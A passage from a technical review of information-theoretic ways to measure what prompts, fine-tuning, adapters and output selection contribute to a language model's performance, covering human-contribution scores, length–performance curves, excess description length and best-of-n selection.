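On the test dates the three values are nearly equal, with the list of answers slightly ahead. Testing on new dates shows that the list only helps with the dates it contains, but it doesn't distinguish the two models, since both now get the weekdays right. Only the prompt's length shows that one model already had the method and that the elicitor had to supply it to the other.

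A prompt's length can also help show what it contributes to a single output, where there is nothing new to test it on. An unexpected answer usually takes a model about as many bits to encode in a prompt as in the output. A prompt that contains the answer is therefore seldom much shorter than its value in bits, but one that names a known method can be much shorter. A long prompt may contain the answer, a method or only padding, so somebody has to read it to find out which.

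### A human share of the text

People who want to know who wrote something usually prefer a percentage to a number of bits. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, get one by dividing the prompt value by the output's unprompted codelength. With x for the human's input, y for the output and I for codelength, their score is

φ = ( I(y) − I(y | x) ) / I(y).

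In the example of one value and two lengths, φ is 35/40, or 87.5%. If the prompt took a longer output from 400 bits to 365, it would again contribute 35 bits, but φ would be only 8.75%.

To test the score, Xie and colleagues took 2,000 each of paper abstracts, news articles, patent abstracts and poems. They asked six language models to polish the full text, or to write a new one from its summary, its title or, except for poems, a subject of a few words. Each model wrote five versions per request. When Llama-3 and Mixtral, two models with public weights, scored their own outputs, the typical score fell at each step from polishing the full text to writing from a subject, in every kind of writing. The order also held when these two models scored text by the other four, which matters because companies often don't release their models' probabilities.

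This is a fairly easy test, because dividing the number of words supplied by the number produced would have given the same order. A full news article averaged 533 words, its summary 78, its title 9 and its subject 4.

The comparison with human judgement has a similar weakness. For each of 1,500 pairs of input-output examples, three annotators chose the example with more human contribution. The majority choice had the higher score in 95.93% of pairs. But Xie and colleagues included only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1. Their instructions also defined human contribution as the information in the input relative to the total information in the output, so the annotators were estimating nearly the same ratio that the formula computes.

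As the score's definition implies, longer outputs from the same title scored lower, and so did outputs sampled with more randomness. Telling the model to use rare words or to imitate human writing, as someone might to inflate the score, made little difference. In a sample of real ChatGPT conversations, requests to edit a text generally scored higher than requests for creative writing. For example, one editing request scored 92.86% and one creative request scored 16.14%.

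The share not credited to the human, 1 − φ, is I(y | x) / I(y), which measures how unpredictable the output remains after the prompt, not what the model knew. In the chorus example, φ is 580/600, so someone who typed a song title would get 97% of the credit for lyrics that came from the model's weights. The experiments involved generating new or reworked text, so they weren't designed to test this case. Xie and colleagues warn against equating informational contribution with creativity or originality, and note that a person's editing and selection may also matter.

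They also offer an estimate for text whose prompt is unknown. They assume that some prompt made the output predictable enough for its average codelength per token to fall below a threshold set from typical model outputs. The estimated minimum human share is one minus the ratio of the threshold to the text's average codelength per token without a prompt. A text that averages four times the threshold gets 75%, and one below the threshold gets a negative share. This version agreed with the annotators on 92.87% of the same pairs. However, it depends only on how improbable the text is under the scoring model, so random characters would get a very high human share whoever or whatever produced them.

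## Finding the shortest addition that reaches a given score

An elicitor can add more than a prompt to a model. In the weekday example, one team wrote out a method and another fine-tuned its model on several thousand dates. The number of prompt tokens can't be compared directly with the number of training examples.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues compare all such additions on one scale by turning each into a complete program, counting its bits, and measuring its score. They keep the programs that score highest for their length.

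### Turning each addition into a program

Each program is a Python script, usually with a second file that the script loads. If the addition is a prompt, the second file holds its compressed text. Some prompts contained only a few solved examples, and others also explained the task.

If the addition is training data, the second file holds the examples, compressed in the same way. The program decodes the examples one batch at a time and adjusts the model's weights to make each batch more probable. After the last batch, it answers the test questions with the new weights. It doesn't have to store those weights, because it can produce them again.

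With an adapter, the training happens beforehand, and the second file holds the numbers that came out of it. The usual design is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). It leaves a weight matrix W, with d rows and k columns, unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + AB.

A has d rows and r columns, and B has r rows and k columns, so the adapter has r(d + k) numbers for each matrix. At 16 bits per number, an adapter with r = 1 for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix takes 131,072 bits, compared with 268 million for the matrix itself. In a variant called Bayesian-LoRA, training also sets r and the number of bits per number. For the longest additions, Vergara-Browne and colleagues fine-tuned every weight in the model and counted 16 bits for each.

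The number of bits needed to encode training data depends on what the model can already predict. Suppose the examples are 1,000 random dates from a span of 200 years, each with its weekday. Each date takes about 16 bits. Its weekday takes another 2.81 bits if the model predicts no better than chance, and 0.07 if the model is almost always right. The file is about 19,000 bits for the first model and 16,200 for the second, and most of those bits encode the dates. A script that generated 1,000 consecutive dates with a short loop could eliminate nearly all of the date bits, and might train the model just as well.

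For each kind of addition, the group varied the settings and recorded the length and score of every program. They then dropped a program if another was at least as short and scored at least as high. The lengths and scores of the remaining programs form the length–performance curve.

### Three models on three tasks

The models were SmolLM3, with 3 billion weights, and two versions of Olmo3, with 7 and 32 billion. Their developers have published the training data as well as the weights. The main experiments used weights from the end of the first stage of pre-training, before any post-training.

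One task was GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. Another was English-to-French translation, scored by BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations on a scale from 0 to 100. The last was IFEval, a set of instructions that a program can check, such as to write a required number of words.

| Model | Task | Program length in bits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-32B | Mathematics | 4,358 | 72.2% |
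| Olmo3-32B | Mathematics | about 1.2 million | 78.4% |
| Olmo3-7B | Mathematics | 5 million | 67.6% |
| SmolLM3 | Mathematics | 50 billion | 58.4% |
| Olmo3-7B | Translation | 3,992 | 34.43 BLEU |
| Olmo3-7B | Instructions | 25 million | 68.5% |

Without any addition, Olmo3-7B scored 22.63 on translation, and none of the three models reached 30% on the mathematics. Short programs produced most of the improvement. For Olmo3-32B, a program about 275 times as long as the shortest one in the table gained only another six percentage points, and even longer programs added little.

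The shortest programs on the curves mostly came from prompts, the middle ones from training data and the longest from adapters. An evaluator who tried only adapters would therefore have concluded that the models needed far more help than they did. The group also tested an earlier method that retrains only a model's output layer. Its failure on reasoning tasks had been used as evidence that such tasks need more than superficial adaptation. The method produced programs that were neither short nor accurate, so its failure is stronger evidence of a limit in the method than of one in the models.

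The 50-billion-bit program for SmolLM3 probably contained a complete fine-tuned model, since three billion weights at 16 bits each come to 48 billion bits. A program that includes all its own weights doesn't need the original ones, so its score is no evidence of what they contained. A much shorter program should reach about the same score by storing the training examples and repeating the fine-tuning. Vergara-Browne and colleagues put the whole mathematics training set at about 30 million bits, less than a thousandth of the longer program's length. They make a similar argument against work that compresses the changes from fine-tuning to one bit per weight. For SmolLM3, that is still 3 billion bits, a hundred times the size of the data that caused the changes.

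### Random weights and post-trained weights

A short program's success would reveal little about pre-training if the same methods also worked on an untrained network. The group therefore repeated the mathematics and instruction experiments with randomly initialised versions of SmolLM3 and Olmo3-7B. Olmo3-7B's best scores from random weights were 1.1% on mathematics and 26.6% on instructions, compared with 67.6% and 68.5% from pre-trained weights. The 26.6% is less surprising given that a text can satisfy some instructions by accident.

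The controls show that the methods relied heavily on pre-training, but they don't rule out a program that works from random weights. The longest programs had room to replace every weight, so one that wrote in the weights of a good model would have scored well from any starting point. Training on the task's examples alone doesn't find such a program.

Post-training had a large effect on program length. For the post-trained versions of both models, making the program longer than about 10^4 bits hardly improved the score, whereas the pre-trained Olmo3-7B needed 5 million bits to reach its best result in mathematics. Post-training also raised SmolLM3's best score from 58.4% to 82.8% on mathematics and from 49.6% to 70.5% on instructions.

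Vergara-Browne and colleagues warn that the developers had included the training data for both tasks in post-training, which could explain part of the fall from millions of bits to thousands. SmolLM3's post-training data, for instance, contained synthetic questions based on GSM8K's training problems and exercises built on IFEval's rules. The weights may therefore have already contained the information that an elicitor would otherwise have had to supply. This doesn't matter to someone asking how much help the released model needs, but it means the fall can't be read as the normal effect of post-training on a task the developers hadn't prepared for.

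### How much of the shortest programs is prompt

Splitting the 4,358-bit program into 3,704 bits of script and 654 bits of prompt assumes that a prompting method produced it. The program can't have contained a LoRA adapter, because 4,358 bits hold at most 272 numbers of 16 bits each, and even an adapter with r = 1 needs thousands of numbers for a single matrix in a model of this size. The program might have contained one or two training examples, but a prompt is more likely, since prompting produced most of the shortest programs. The table makes the same assumption in dividing the script further and adding the translation result.

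| Part of the program | Mathematics, Olmo3-32B | Translation, Olmo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Script that runs the model with no addition | 2,952 bits | 2,952 bits |
| Extra code for decoding a prompt | 752 bits | 752 bits |
| The prompt | 654 bits | 288 bits |
| Total | 4,358 bits | 3,992 bits |

The script accounts for 85% of the mathematics program and 93% of the translation program. At about three bits per token, the mathematics prompt would be about 220 tokens long, enough for one or two solved problems. Its 654 bits come to about half a bit for each of the 1,319 problems in GSM8K's test set, far too few to list the answers. The ability to solve the problems must have come almost entirely from the weights. A model that has only been pre-trained tends to continue a text in any plausible direction, and the prompt may have done little more than show it that a worked solution should come next.

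The script's length also obscures differences between prompts that an evaluator would want to see. A 10-bit prompt gives a program of 3,714 bits and a 600-bit prompt gives one of 4,304, which are practically the same point on a graph that runs from thousands of bits to tens of billions. But only the longer prompt has room to explain a method. For a post-trained model whose score levels off near 10^4 bits, nearly all of the interesting part of the curve lies where the script makes up much of the program's length.

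One solution is to treat the script as part of the reference machine whenever it is the same for every prompt, and to report its length separately. This shortens every prompting program by the same 3,704 bits, so their order doesn't change. Comparisons with adapters need more care because script length varies between methods.

### Why an adapter's file overstates its information

Counting 16 bits per number gives an adapter's size on disk, but much of that space may hold nothing useful. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much information a model's weights can store. They trained small models from scratch on sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Such a sequence contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits and has no pattern to learn, so a model can predict it only by memorising it. To calculate how much the model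 stored, they subtracted the data's codelength under the trained model from the total information in the data.

As the dataset grew, this amount rose and then levelled off at around 3.6 bits per parameter (a parameter is one trainable number). The average was 3.51 bits for models trained with 16-bit numbers and 3.83 for models trained with 32-bit numbers, so doubling the file size increased its capacity by only 9%. By this measure, a 16-bit model file is about four and a half times as large as the random data it can store.

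Other experiments have given lower figures. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites earlier work in which models stored 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times, but only 1 bit after 100 times. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.8 bits with random labels. The most relevant figures come from *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026), which tested adapters directly and found 2.0 to 3.4 bits per parameter on a small model and 2.0 to 2.5 on Qwen2.5, Alibaba's family of open models. A typical adapter for a model with 7 billion weights has about 40 million parameters. Its file uses 16 bits per parameter, or 640 million bits in total, but the adapter can store only 80 million bits of information at 2 bits per parameter.

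But to lower the bound on C(T_δ | θ), an evaluator has to produce a shorter file that still reaches the score, and can't simply divide the length of the file by eight. Bayesian-LoRA is one way to try this. The capacity is also a maximum, and a particular adapter may contain much less. The whole mathematics training set is smaller than 80 million bits, so an adapter of this size could hold a general method, every example word for word, or a small change that brings out an existing ability. Its length doesn't show which it holds, so excess description length is calculated from the losses during training instead.

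Even a change to billions of weights can have a very short description. *Neural Thickets* (2026) found that, for some tasks, most random changes to a pre-trained model's weights improve its accuracy. Suppose that one random change in a thousand reaches the target score. An elicitor can generate changes with a random-number generator, using 1, 2, 3 and so on as its starting value, or seed, until one works. The successful seed will typically take about 10 bits to write down. Those 10 bits and a short script specify the whole change, which would take about 10^11 bits to store directly.

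### Reasoning with 13 parameters

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, deliberately looked for the smallest adapter that would work. Theirs changes each weight matrix W as follows:

W′ = W + UΣ(v_1 P_1 + … + v_u P_u)Vᵀ.

The matrices U, Σ and V come from W and give the directions in which it acts most strongly. The matrices P_1 to P_u are random and stay fixed. Training sets only the numbers v_1 to v_u, and many weight matrices can share them, so the adapter can be as small as a single number. An adapter with 13 numbers of 16 bits each takes up 208 bits.

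Reinforcement learning set the values of the added parameters. The model attempts a problem several times, a program marks each answer right or wrong, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. On GSM8K, training 13 parameters this way raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy from 76% to 91%, and training 120 raised it to 95%. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate written solutions, reached only 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120.

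Morris and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from what the model has to absorb. A mark of right or wrong carries at most one bit, which is about success, while a written solution carries many more, with nothing to separate the reasoning from incidental wording. Direct measurements of adapters in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* fit this explanation. At the same accuracy, supervised fine-tuning stored about three times as much information specific to the training data as reinforcement learning did.

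Because the adapter is so short, it can't have memorised the training set. It has less than 0.03 bits for each of the 7,500 training problems. A standard bound from learning theory makes the point exact. Suppose an elicitor chooses b bits of a program after seeing n randomly drawn problems. With 99% probability, the program's score on those problems is above its true score by no more than

√( (b ln 2 + ln 100) / 2n ).

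For 208 bits and 7,500 problems, the bound is 10 percentage points. For the 640-million-bit adapter it is far above 100 points, so it guarantees nothing. The bound also assumes that the model's weights don't depend on the problems, which may be false here. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen models may have seen similar examples in pre-training. Meta's Llama models needed about 500 parameters to reach 85%, and Qwen generally needed about a tenth as many parameters as Llama for equal performance.

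The size of the improvement is uncertain too. In a second set of experiments, with different training problems and settings, the same Qwen model scored 88.2% on GSM8K before training and 91.8% with 13 parameters. The 88.2% came from another group's paper, so differences in test conditions may account for some of the gap between the two baselines. If 88.2% is the fairer baseline, the adapter added less than 4 points instead of 15. The gains were larger on harder tests, including a rise from 30.0% to 54.5% on a set of competition problems, but that baseline also came from the other group's paper.

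One explanation the paper offers is that the model already had the necessary knowledge and only had to change its style, for example by writing longer solutions. That would make the result a case of elicitation. However, all the tests were in mathematics, and the paper leaves open whether such small adapters would work in other fields.

The 208 bits also exclude the script that calculates U, Σ and V, generates the random matrices and applies the changes. Under Vergara-Browne and colleagues' accounting, the complete program would probably take thousands of bits. But there is no reason to reduce the count to 3.5 bits per parameter. In adapters smaller than a kilobyte, 32-bit numbers worked better than 16-bit ones even for the same total number of bits, so the extra precision seems to have been useful.

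Neither project counts the effort of finding the program. A training run on GSM8K went through 7,500 problems three times with four attempts at each, or 90,000 attempts. Trying seven learning rates with three random seeds each brings the total to about 1.9 million attempts for every adapter size. Vergara-Browne and colleagues likewise count a finished adapter but not the examples used to train it or the unsuccessful runs. They also tried to shorten their programs by combining a little training data with a few trained parameters. Extensive experiments brought no improvement, and they couldn't tell whether their curve was already close to the minimum or the idea was a poor one.

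## Telling elicitation from teaching in fine-tuning

When a team fine-tunes a model on several thousand dates, the examples may teach it the calendar or only bring out an ability it already had. The losses recorded during training help distinguish the two, but the score and the size of the training file do not. A model that already has the ability should predict the answers well after a few examples, while one that lacks it should predict them badly for much longer. Donoway and colleagues express this difference in bits as the excess description length (EDL).

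### Sending labels by training on them

EDL relies on prequential ("predictive sequential") coding, a method from the 1980s. Suppose a sender has 1,000 dates with their weekdays, and a receiver has only the dates. Both have identical copies of a model and have agreed on every training detail, including the random seeds. The sender encodes the first weekday using the model's probabilities, which takes −log2 p bits if the model gave the correct day probability p. The receiver decodes it using the same probabilities. Each then trains their copy on that example, so the copies stay identical, and the sender encodes the second weekday with the updated model.

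By the end, the receiver has every weekday and the same trained model as the sender, without being sent any weights. Training on the same examples again doesn't lengthen the message, because the receiver already has the labels. In practice, training uses batches, so the sender encodes a whole batch before either side updates its model.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues' training programs work much like prequential coding, except that they also count the inputs. Prequential coding gives the receiver the inputs without counting them, so it misses any help they contain. An elicitor could put a full explanation of the calendar into every training question, and prequential coding would still count only the weekdays given as answers.

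### Subtracting what the final model can't predict

Write ℓ(θ; x, y) for the codelength of label y, given input x, under a model with weights θ. The weights are θ_0 before training and θ_i after the first i examples. The whole message then takes

MDL = ℓ(θ_0; x_1, y_1) + ℓ(θ_1; x_2, y_2) + … + ℓ(θ_{n−1}; x_n, y_n).

This is the sum of the training losses on the first pass through the data, where the model meets each example before training on it. It counts the information in the labels, including whatever the model never learns to predict. To remove that part, Donoway and colleagues subtract the bits that the final model, with weights θ*, would need for the same number of new examples:

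EDL = MDL − n × L_test(θ*).

L_test is the average loss on a test set from the same distribution. The final model may have gone through the training data many times, but MDL includes only the first pass.

Earlier researchers divided the total in similar ways. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) credits Léonard Blier and Yann Ollivier (2018) with the argument that a prequential message must contain a description of the trained network, since the receiver ends up with both the network and the data. Elena Voita and Ivan Titov (2020) also split such a message into a model part and a data part. William Whitney and colleagues (2021) defined surplus description length (SDL), which subtracts from the total n times the lowest loss that any setting of the weights could achieve. That loss is usually unknown, so EDL uses the final model's loss instead.

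### Two runs with the same EDL

Suppose two models each train on five examples, with the following losses in bits.

| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| First-pass losses | 2.0, 1.0, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 2.0, 2.0, 1.9, 1.7, 1.4 |
| Sum | 4.0 | 9.0 |
| Final test loss | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| EDL | 4.0 − 5 × 0.2 = 3.0 | 9.0 − 5 × 1.2 = 3.0 |
| Improvement per example | 1.8 | 0.8 |

Both models absorbed 3.0 bits by this measure, but run A's model now predicts the answers well, while run B's still predicts them badly. Dividing EDL by the improvement gives 1.7 for run A and 3.75 for run B. If no update makes the model worse on average, this ratio lies between 1 and the number of examples. A value of 1 would mean the first example produced the whole improvement.

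Run B's EDL is also low partly because its learning is unfinished. If the best achievable loss is 0.2 bits, its SDL is 9.0 − 5 × 0.2 = 8.0 bits. A small EDL can therefore mean that the model needed little information, has not yet learned much from training, or could already do the task before training. These cases can be distinguished by their starting and final losses.

More data widens the gap between the two runs. If each model trains for only one pass, its loss on each new example is about equal to the test loss it would have had if training had stopped just before that example.

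| Training examples | EDL per example, run A | EDL per example, run B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Donoway and colleagues predict that in elicitation, EDL per example falls as the training set grows, because later examples add little. They say it may rise for a while in teaching, because the model predicts new questions better only after it has seen enough examples.

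### Why the trend rises or falls

One of their toy models shows where the rise comes from. A task consists of K separate concepts that come up equally often, and one example is enough to learn a concept. Learning it lowers the loss on its questions by Δ bits. With u = n/K, the expected EDL per example is about

(Δ/u) × (1 − (1 + u)e^(−u)).

Early on, the model predicts nearly every new example badly, but it would also do badly on most test questions, so the subtraction leaves almost nothing. EDL per example then grows until the number of examples is about 1.79 times the number of concepts, and falls after that. For 100 concepts, it peaks at 179 examples, when the training data has covered about 83 of the concepts. Covering all 100 takes 519 examples on average.

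If there is only one concept and every question uses it, total EDL stays at Δ regardless of the number of examples, so EDL per example is Δ/n and falls from the start. The trend therefore reflects how many examples it takes to cover what the model lacks. An evaluator can miss the rise by starting with too much data. With ten concepts, EDL per example peaks at about 18 examples, so an evaluator whose smallest training set has 50 would see only the fall.

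Elicitation can work with very few examples because they may only need to indicate which of the model's abilities to use. Suppose a model can work out the weekday for a date, but nothing indicates which of eight languages it should answer in. If the first training answer is "dimanche", it takes 3 bits to encode and shows that the answers should be in French. The EDL is 3 bits, but every later answer now takes 3 fewer bits to encode, which saves 3,000 bits over 1,000 test dates.

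Donoway and colleagues also write that a label can share far more information with the underlying rule than the label's own entropy, which is its average codelength. This can't be right, because the information that two variables share never exceeds the entropy of either. Their formal result limits one label's contribution to log2 k bits, where k is the number of possible labels. That limit is correct as an average, but a single unexpected label can exceed it. If 1,023 of 1,024 equally likely rules predict "no" for some question, the answer "yes" takes ten bits to encode and eliminates all but one rule. But "yes" is the right answer in only one of 1,024 such cases, so the label provides about 0.01 bits on average.

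### Format, rare questions and random labels

Learning the form of an answer can look like elicitation even when the model lacks the ability to do the task. Suppose every training answer begins with "The answer is", that these words account for 6 bits the first time and none afterwards, and that the task has 100 concepts worth 3 bits each. EDL per example starts at about 6 bits, falls to 0.6 with 25 examples, and then rises to 0.9 with 180. An evaluator who stopped at 25 examples would see the elicitation pattern, although those examples would have covered fewer than a quarter of the concepts.

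Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the words that contain the answer, or teaching the format beforehand. Real training runs may have the same problem. *Tina* (2025), which trained small reasoning models with adapters and reinforcement learning, suggests that the adapters were efficient because they mainly learned the form of good reasoning.

Another toy model concerns abilities that matter on only a few questions. A rule that lowers the loss by Δ bits on a fraction π of the questions lowers the average loss by π × Δ. If one test date in 100 requires a special century rule, a model that goes from guessing those weekdays to knowing them lowers its loss by 2.81 bits on each, but its average loss falls by only 0.03 bits. The EDL on a broad test can therefore be small even when the model improves greatly on a narrow part of it, so an evaluator interested in that part should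 measure it separately.

Training and test questions must then come from the same narrow distribution. If 100 training examples take 2 bits each and the test examples take 1 bit each, a model that learns nothing still gets an EDL of 200 − 100 = 100 bits.

Random labels give a baseline for checking the method. If someone shuffles the weekdays among 100 dates, a model that spreads its probability evenly needs 281 bits to encode the training labels and the same for 100 new ones, so its EDL is zero. A model that memorises the shuffled answers and becomes overconfident on new dates may end with a test loss of 4 bits per date, which makes its EDL 281 − 400 = −119 bits. Donoway and colleagues prove that EDL is non-negative on average if no update increases the expected loss on new data, but this kind of overfitting breaks that condition.

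The baseline also assumes that the model starts with sensible probabilities. If every answer is a weekday but the model initially gives other answers substantial probability, it can learn to favor weekdays even from shuffled labels, and its EDL will be above zero.

Yang and colleagues criticise EDL for depending on test data. They prefer prequential regret, a related quantity that subtracts the final model's loss on the training labels instead of its test loss. In their image-classification experiments, regret had a correlation above 0.9 with the gap between training and test performance. But regret includes memorised answers, so a model that has perfectly memorised the 100 shuffled weekdays has a regret of 281 bits. An evaluator still needs the test set to find out whether an ability carries over to new questions.

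### Why EDL isn't the length of a program

To rebuild run A's trained model, the receiver needs all 4.0 bits of labels, together with the inputs, the starting model and the training instructions, so a 3.0-bit message is not enough. EDL estimates how much of the 4.0-bit message concerns the model, but it doesn't give an upper bound on the conditional task complexity C(T_δ | θ).

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) uses nearly the same calculation, the area under a training-loss curve above its final value, and explains why it isn't rigorous. Like any estimate of I(T_δ; θ), the result is a difference between two upper bounds, so it may be too high or too low. Even if a program of the estimated length exists, it may take far longer to run than the original training.

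*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) gives a method that does produce a decodable description of a model. A student model generates possible training samples from a shared random seed, and a teacher model chooses among them. The message records only the choices, which take few bits wherever the student and teacher already agree. In the comparisons in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, the subtraction typically gave a figure several times larger than this code did. The two methods agreed fairly well on which datasets contained more learnable structure, but requential coding was usually two to ten times slower. The models in those comparisons started from random weights, so the subtraction's error could differ in size in fine-tuning.

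### Training a handful of parameters

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, presented at NeurIPS 2025, limits how many weights training may change. It reports results as a share of the gap in score between the pre-trained model and the same model after full fine-tuning. If those two models score 20% and 80%, a score of 50% recovers half the gap.

Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. As the number of trained parameters grew, the share recovered followed a logistic curve, rising slowly, then steeply, and then levelling off. The pattern held across tasks, model sizes and model families, and for reasoning models.

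At 16 bits each, 100 parameters take 1,600 bits, assuming a short random seed determines which parameters to train. Without a seed, specifying the position of each parameter among a billion weights takes about 30 bits, so the positions would take more bits than the values.

Closing half the gap to full fine-tuning can also be a large or a small improvement. If full fine-tuning reaches 72%, a model that goes from 70% to 71% has closed half the gap. So has a model that goes from 20% to 50% if full fine-tuning reaches 80%.

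*Bits That Count*, presented at ICML 2026, measured EDL itself on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough to elicit much of a model's best performance. Teaching took orders of magnitude more information than elicitation to reach comparable performance.

The number of examples alone would be a poor substitute for this measurement. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on as few as 29 solutions written out by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. The 32-billion-parameter model recovered substantial reasoning performance, while the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models gained little or got worse. If each solution had 5,000 tokens at one bit per token, the 29 solutions would contain 145,000 bits, many of them in incidental wording that no model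 could learn to predict.

### Teaching the skill beforehand

A falling trend in EDL doesn't prove that an ability was latent, because easy new material might also produce one. A stronger test changes the model's abilities before the measurement. Donoway and colleagues describe such an experiment from a companion study of Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and TinyStories models with 1 to 14 billion weights. The researchers first trained a model on a relevant skill, such as multiplication written with operator symbols, and then on the target task. Small adapters began to fall behind full fine-tuning at an amount of information about 10 to 100 times smaller than in a model that hadn't been trained on the skill. The trend in EDL per example also changed from the teaching pattern to the elicitation pattern.

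This is better evidence than a comparison between different models because it links the pattern to knowledge that the researchers put there. But the earlier lessons could also have taught the model the form of the answers. Training a model on the same notation with shuffled answers would show how much of the effect came from learning the form. A skill learned just before the measurement may also be easier to elicit than one learned during pre-training, so evaluators need tests on models with planted capabilities too.

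When the companion study shuffled the labels on the target task, EDL fell to near zero, as the toy model predicts. This shows that EDL doesn't merely measure how long or how hard someone trained the model.

### Bits per trained parameter

EDL divided by the number of trained parameters measures how heavily training uses an adapter. Donoway and colleagues report that in elicitation, small adapters began to do clearly worse than full fine-tuning above about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter. In teaching, the threshold was at least 1 bit per parameter. These thresholds imply that an adapter needs at least 1,000 to 10,000 parameters if elicitation adds 100 bits, and up to a million parameters if teaching adds a million bits.

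The upper threshold may plausibly be a storage limit, since adapters can hold at least 2 bits per parameter. But the elicitation threshold is 20 to 200 times lower than that, so those adapters can't have been full. Perhaps a very small adapter often can't make the change that would bring out the ability, even if that change has a short description. Donoway and colleagues leave the reason for the thresholds open.

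The thresholds are most useful for comparisons within one experimental setup until someone explains them. An evaluator could train adapters of decreasing size, find the size at which they start to perform worse than full fine-tuning, and calculate EDL per parameter at that point. A value of 0.05 would suggest elicitation, but less strongly for a new kind of adapter whose thresholds nobody has measured.

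### The choice of training method

EDL depends on the training procedure as well as the model. Suppose someone repeats run A with a lower learning rate and gets first-pass losses of 2.0, 1.8, 1.5, 1.1 and 0.7, then trains for extra passes until the test loss again reaches 0.2. The model, the data and the final performance are the same, but EDL rises from 3.0 to 6.1 bits.

The learning rate can also change the trend in EDL per example. Suppose the slower run always gets enough extra passes to match the test loss that the faster run reached with the same number of examples. Its EDL per example then rises from 1.0 bits with one example to about 1.5 with three, and falls to 1.2 with five. The rise looks like teaching, but it is due to the learning rate alone.

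Donoway and colleagues advise keeping the procedure fixed when comparing models or tasks, but a learning rate that suits one model may be too low for another. Evaluators can check whether their conclusion holds across a range of reasonable settings. They also need an accurate test loss, because the formula multiplies it by n, the number of training examples. With 10,000 examples, an error of 0.01 bits in the test loss changes EDL by 100 bits, which may be more than elicitation requires in total.

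EDL also requires a correct label for every training example, so it applies only to supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning provides only scores for the model's answers. Counting one bit per score gives an upper limit of 90,000 bits for the training run that produced Morris and colleagues' 208-bit adapter. That limit is far too loose to show how much the model absorbed.

Measuring the adapter's size directly works for either kind of training. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) restricted each of about 4,000 numbers in an adapter to one of five shared values, then compressed the result. The compressed adapter for mathematics was 7,726 bits long. Like any file length, this figure includes everything in the adapter, whether or not it helps on new questions.

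### Partly known tasks

Many tasks combine things a model knows with things it doesn't. In the toy task with 100 concepts, suppose one model starts with none of them and another already knows 99. EDL per example rises until about 179 examples for both, because a missing concept comes up equally rarely for either model. The ratio of EDL to improvement is also the same. However, the second model starts with a low loss, and its total EDL is a hundredth of the first's. Judging by the trend alone, both models would seem to be learning the whole task from scratch.

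Donoway and colleagues set no number of bits at which elicitation ends and teaching begins. When a model already knows part of a task, an evaluator can get closer to an answer by measuring the task's components separately. If the model has to read a date in an unfamiliar notation and then work out the weekday, one training set could cover the notation and another the calendar. It would indicate that fine-tuning had mostly taught the model to read the dates if the calendar set gave a large improvement with a small EDL and the notation set had a much larger EDL.

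## Counting what selection contributes

An elicitor supplies prompts, training data and adapters before the model answers, and can also contribute afterwards by choosing which outputs, prompts, runs or problems to report. In the weekday example, the expert kept a correct answer out of twenty for each date.

### Choosing one of n outputs

Suppose a model produces n outputs and a person picks one. The person can identify the choice to somebody who has the same n outputs by sending only its number in the list, which takes log2 n bits. Everything else in the output came from the model and its random numbers.

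The same limit applies to selection's value, meaning the number of bits by which it makes an output more likely. The person can pick an output z only if it appears among the n draws, which happens with probability at most n × P(z). Selection therefore makes z at most n times as likely, so its value is at most log2 n bits. A ten-bit choice among outputs is worth at most ten bits, whereas a short prompt can be worth more than its own length in bits.

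A model that solves a certain kind of problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 1 − 0.999^3000, or about 95%, chance of solving it at least once in 3,000 attempts. Naming the successful attempt takes up to log2 3,000, or 11.6 bits. This slightly overstates what the person had to know, because on average three of the attempts succeed and any of them would do. Picking out the successful thousandth of the outputs takes about 10 bits.

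*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) examines a closer estimate for when a scorer keeps the best of n outputs: the average number of bits by which selection raises the probability of the output it keeps. A standard formula for this is log2 n − 1.44 × (n − 1)/n, which gives 10.1 bits for 3,000 attempts. The formula works well if the model has far more possible outputs than draws, but with few possible outputs the true figure levels off as n grows. For twenty draws of a weekday, the formula gives 2.95 bits and the true figure is 2.42. Over 100 dates, the expert's choices therefore contributed about 242 bits, close to the 281 bits needed to list every answer.

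### Picking by hand and picking by program

If a person chooses one of 3,000 attempts for each of 100 problems, recording these choices takes at most 1,155 bits. The record is a list of 100 numbers, one for each problem. It has no entry for a new problem, so the model goes back to succeeding once in 1,000 attempts on that problem.

For some tasks, a program can make the choice. When the task is to find two factors of a large number, for example, a checker can multiply the model's two proposed factors and compare the product with the original number. If the checker takes 1,000 bits to write, the two ways of choosing compare as follows.

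| | Person picks | Checker picks |
|---|---|---|
| Bits for 100 problems | up to 1,155 | 1,000 |
| Bits for 10,000 problems | up to about 115,500 | 1,000 |
| Success on a new problem, with 3,000 attempts | 0.1%, until someone picks again | 95% |

The evaluator counts the checker once, as part of the elicitor's contribution, or treats it as given if it is a public tool that anyone would use. The checker is shorter than the list of choices when there are 87 or more problems.

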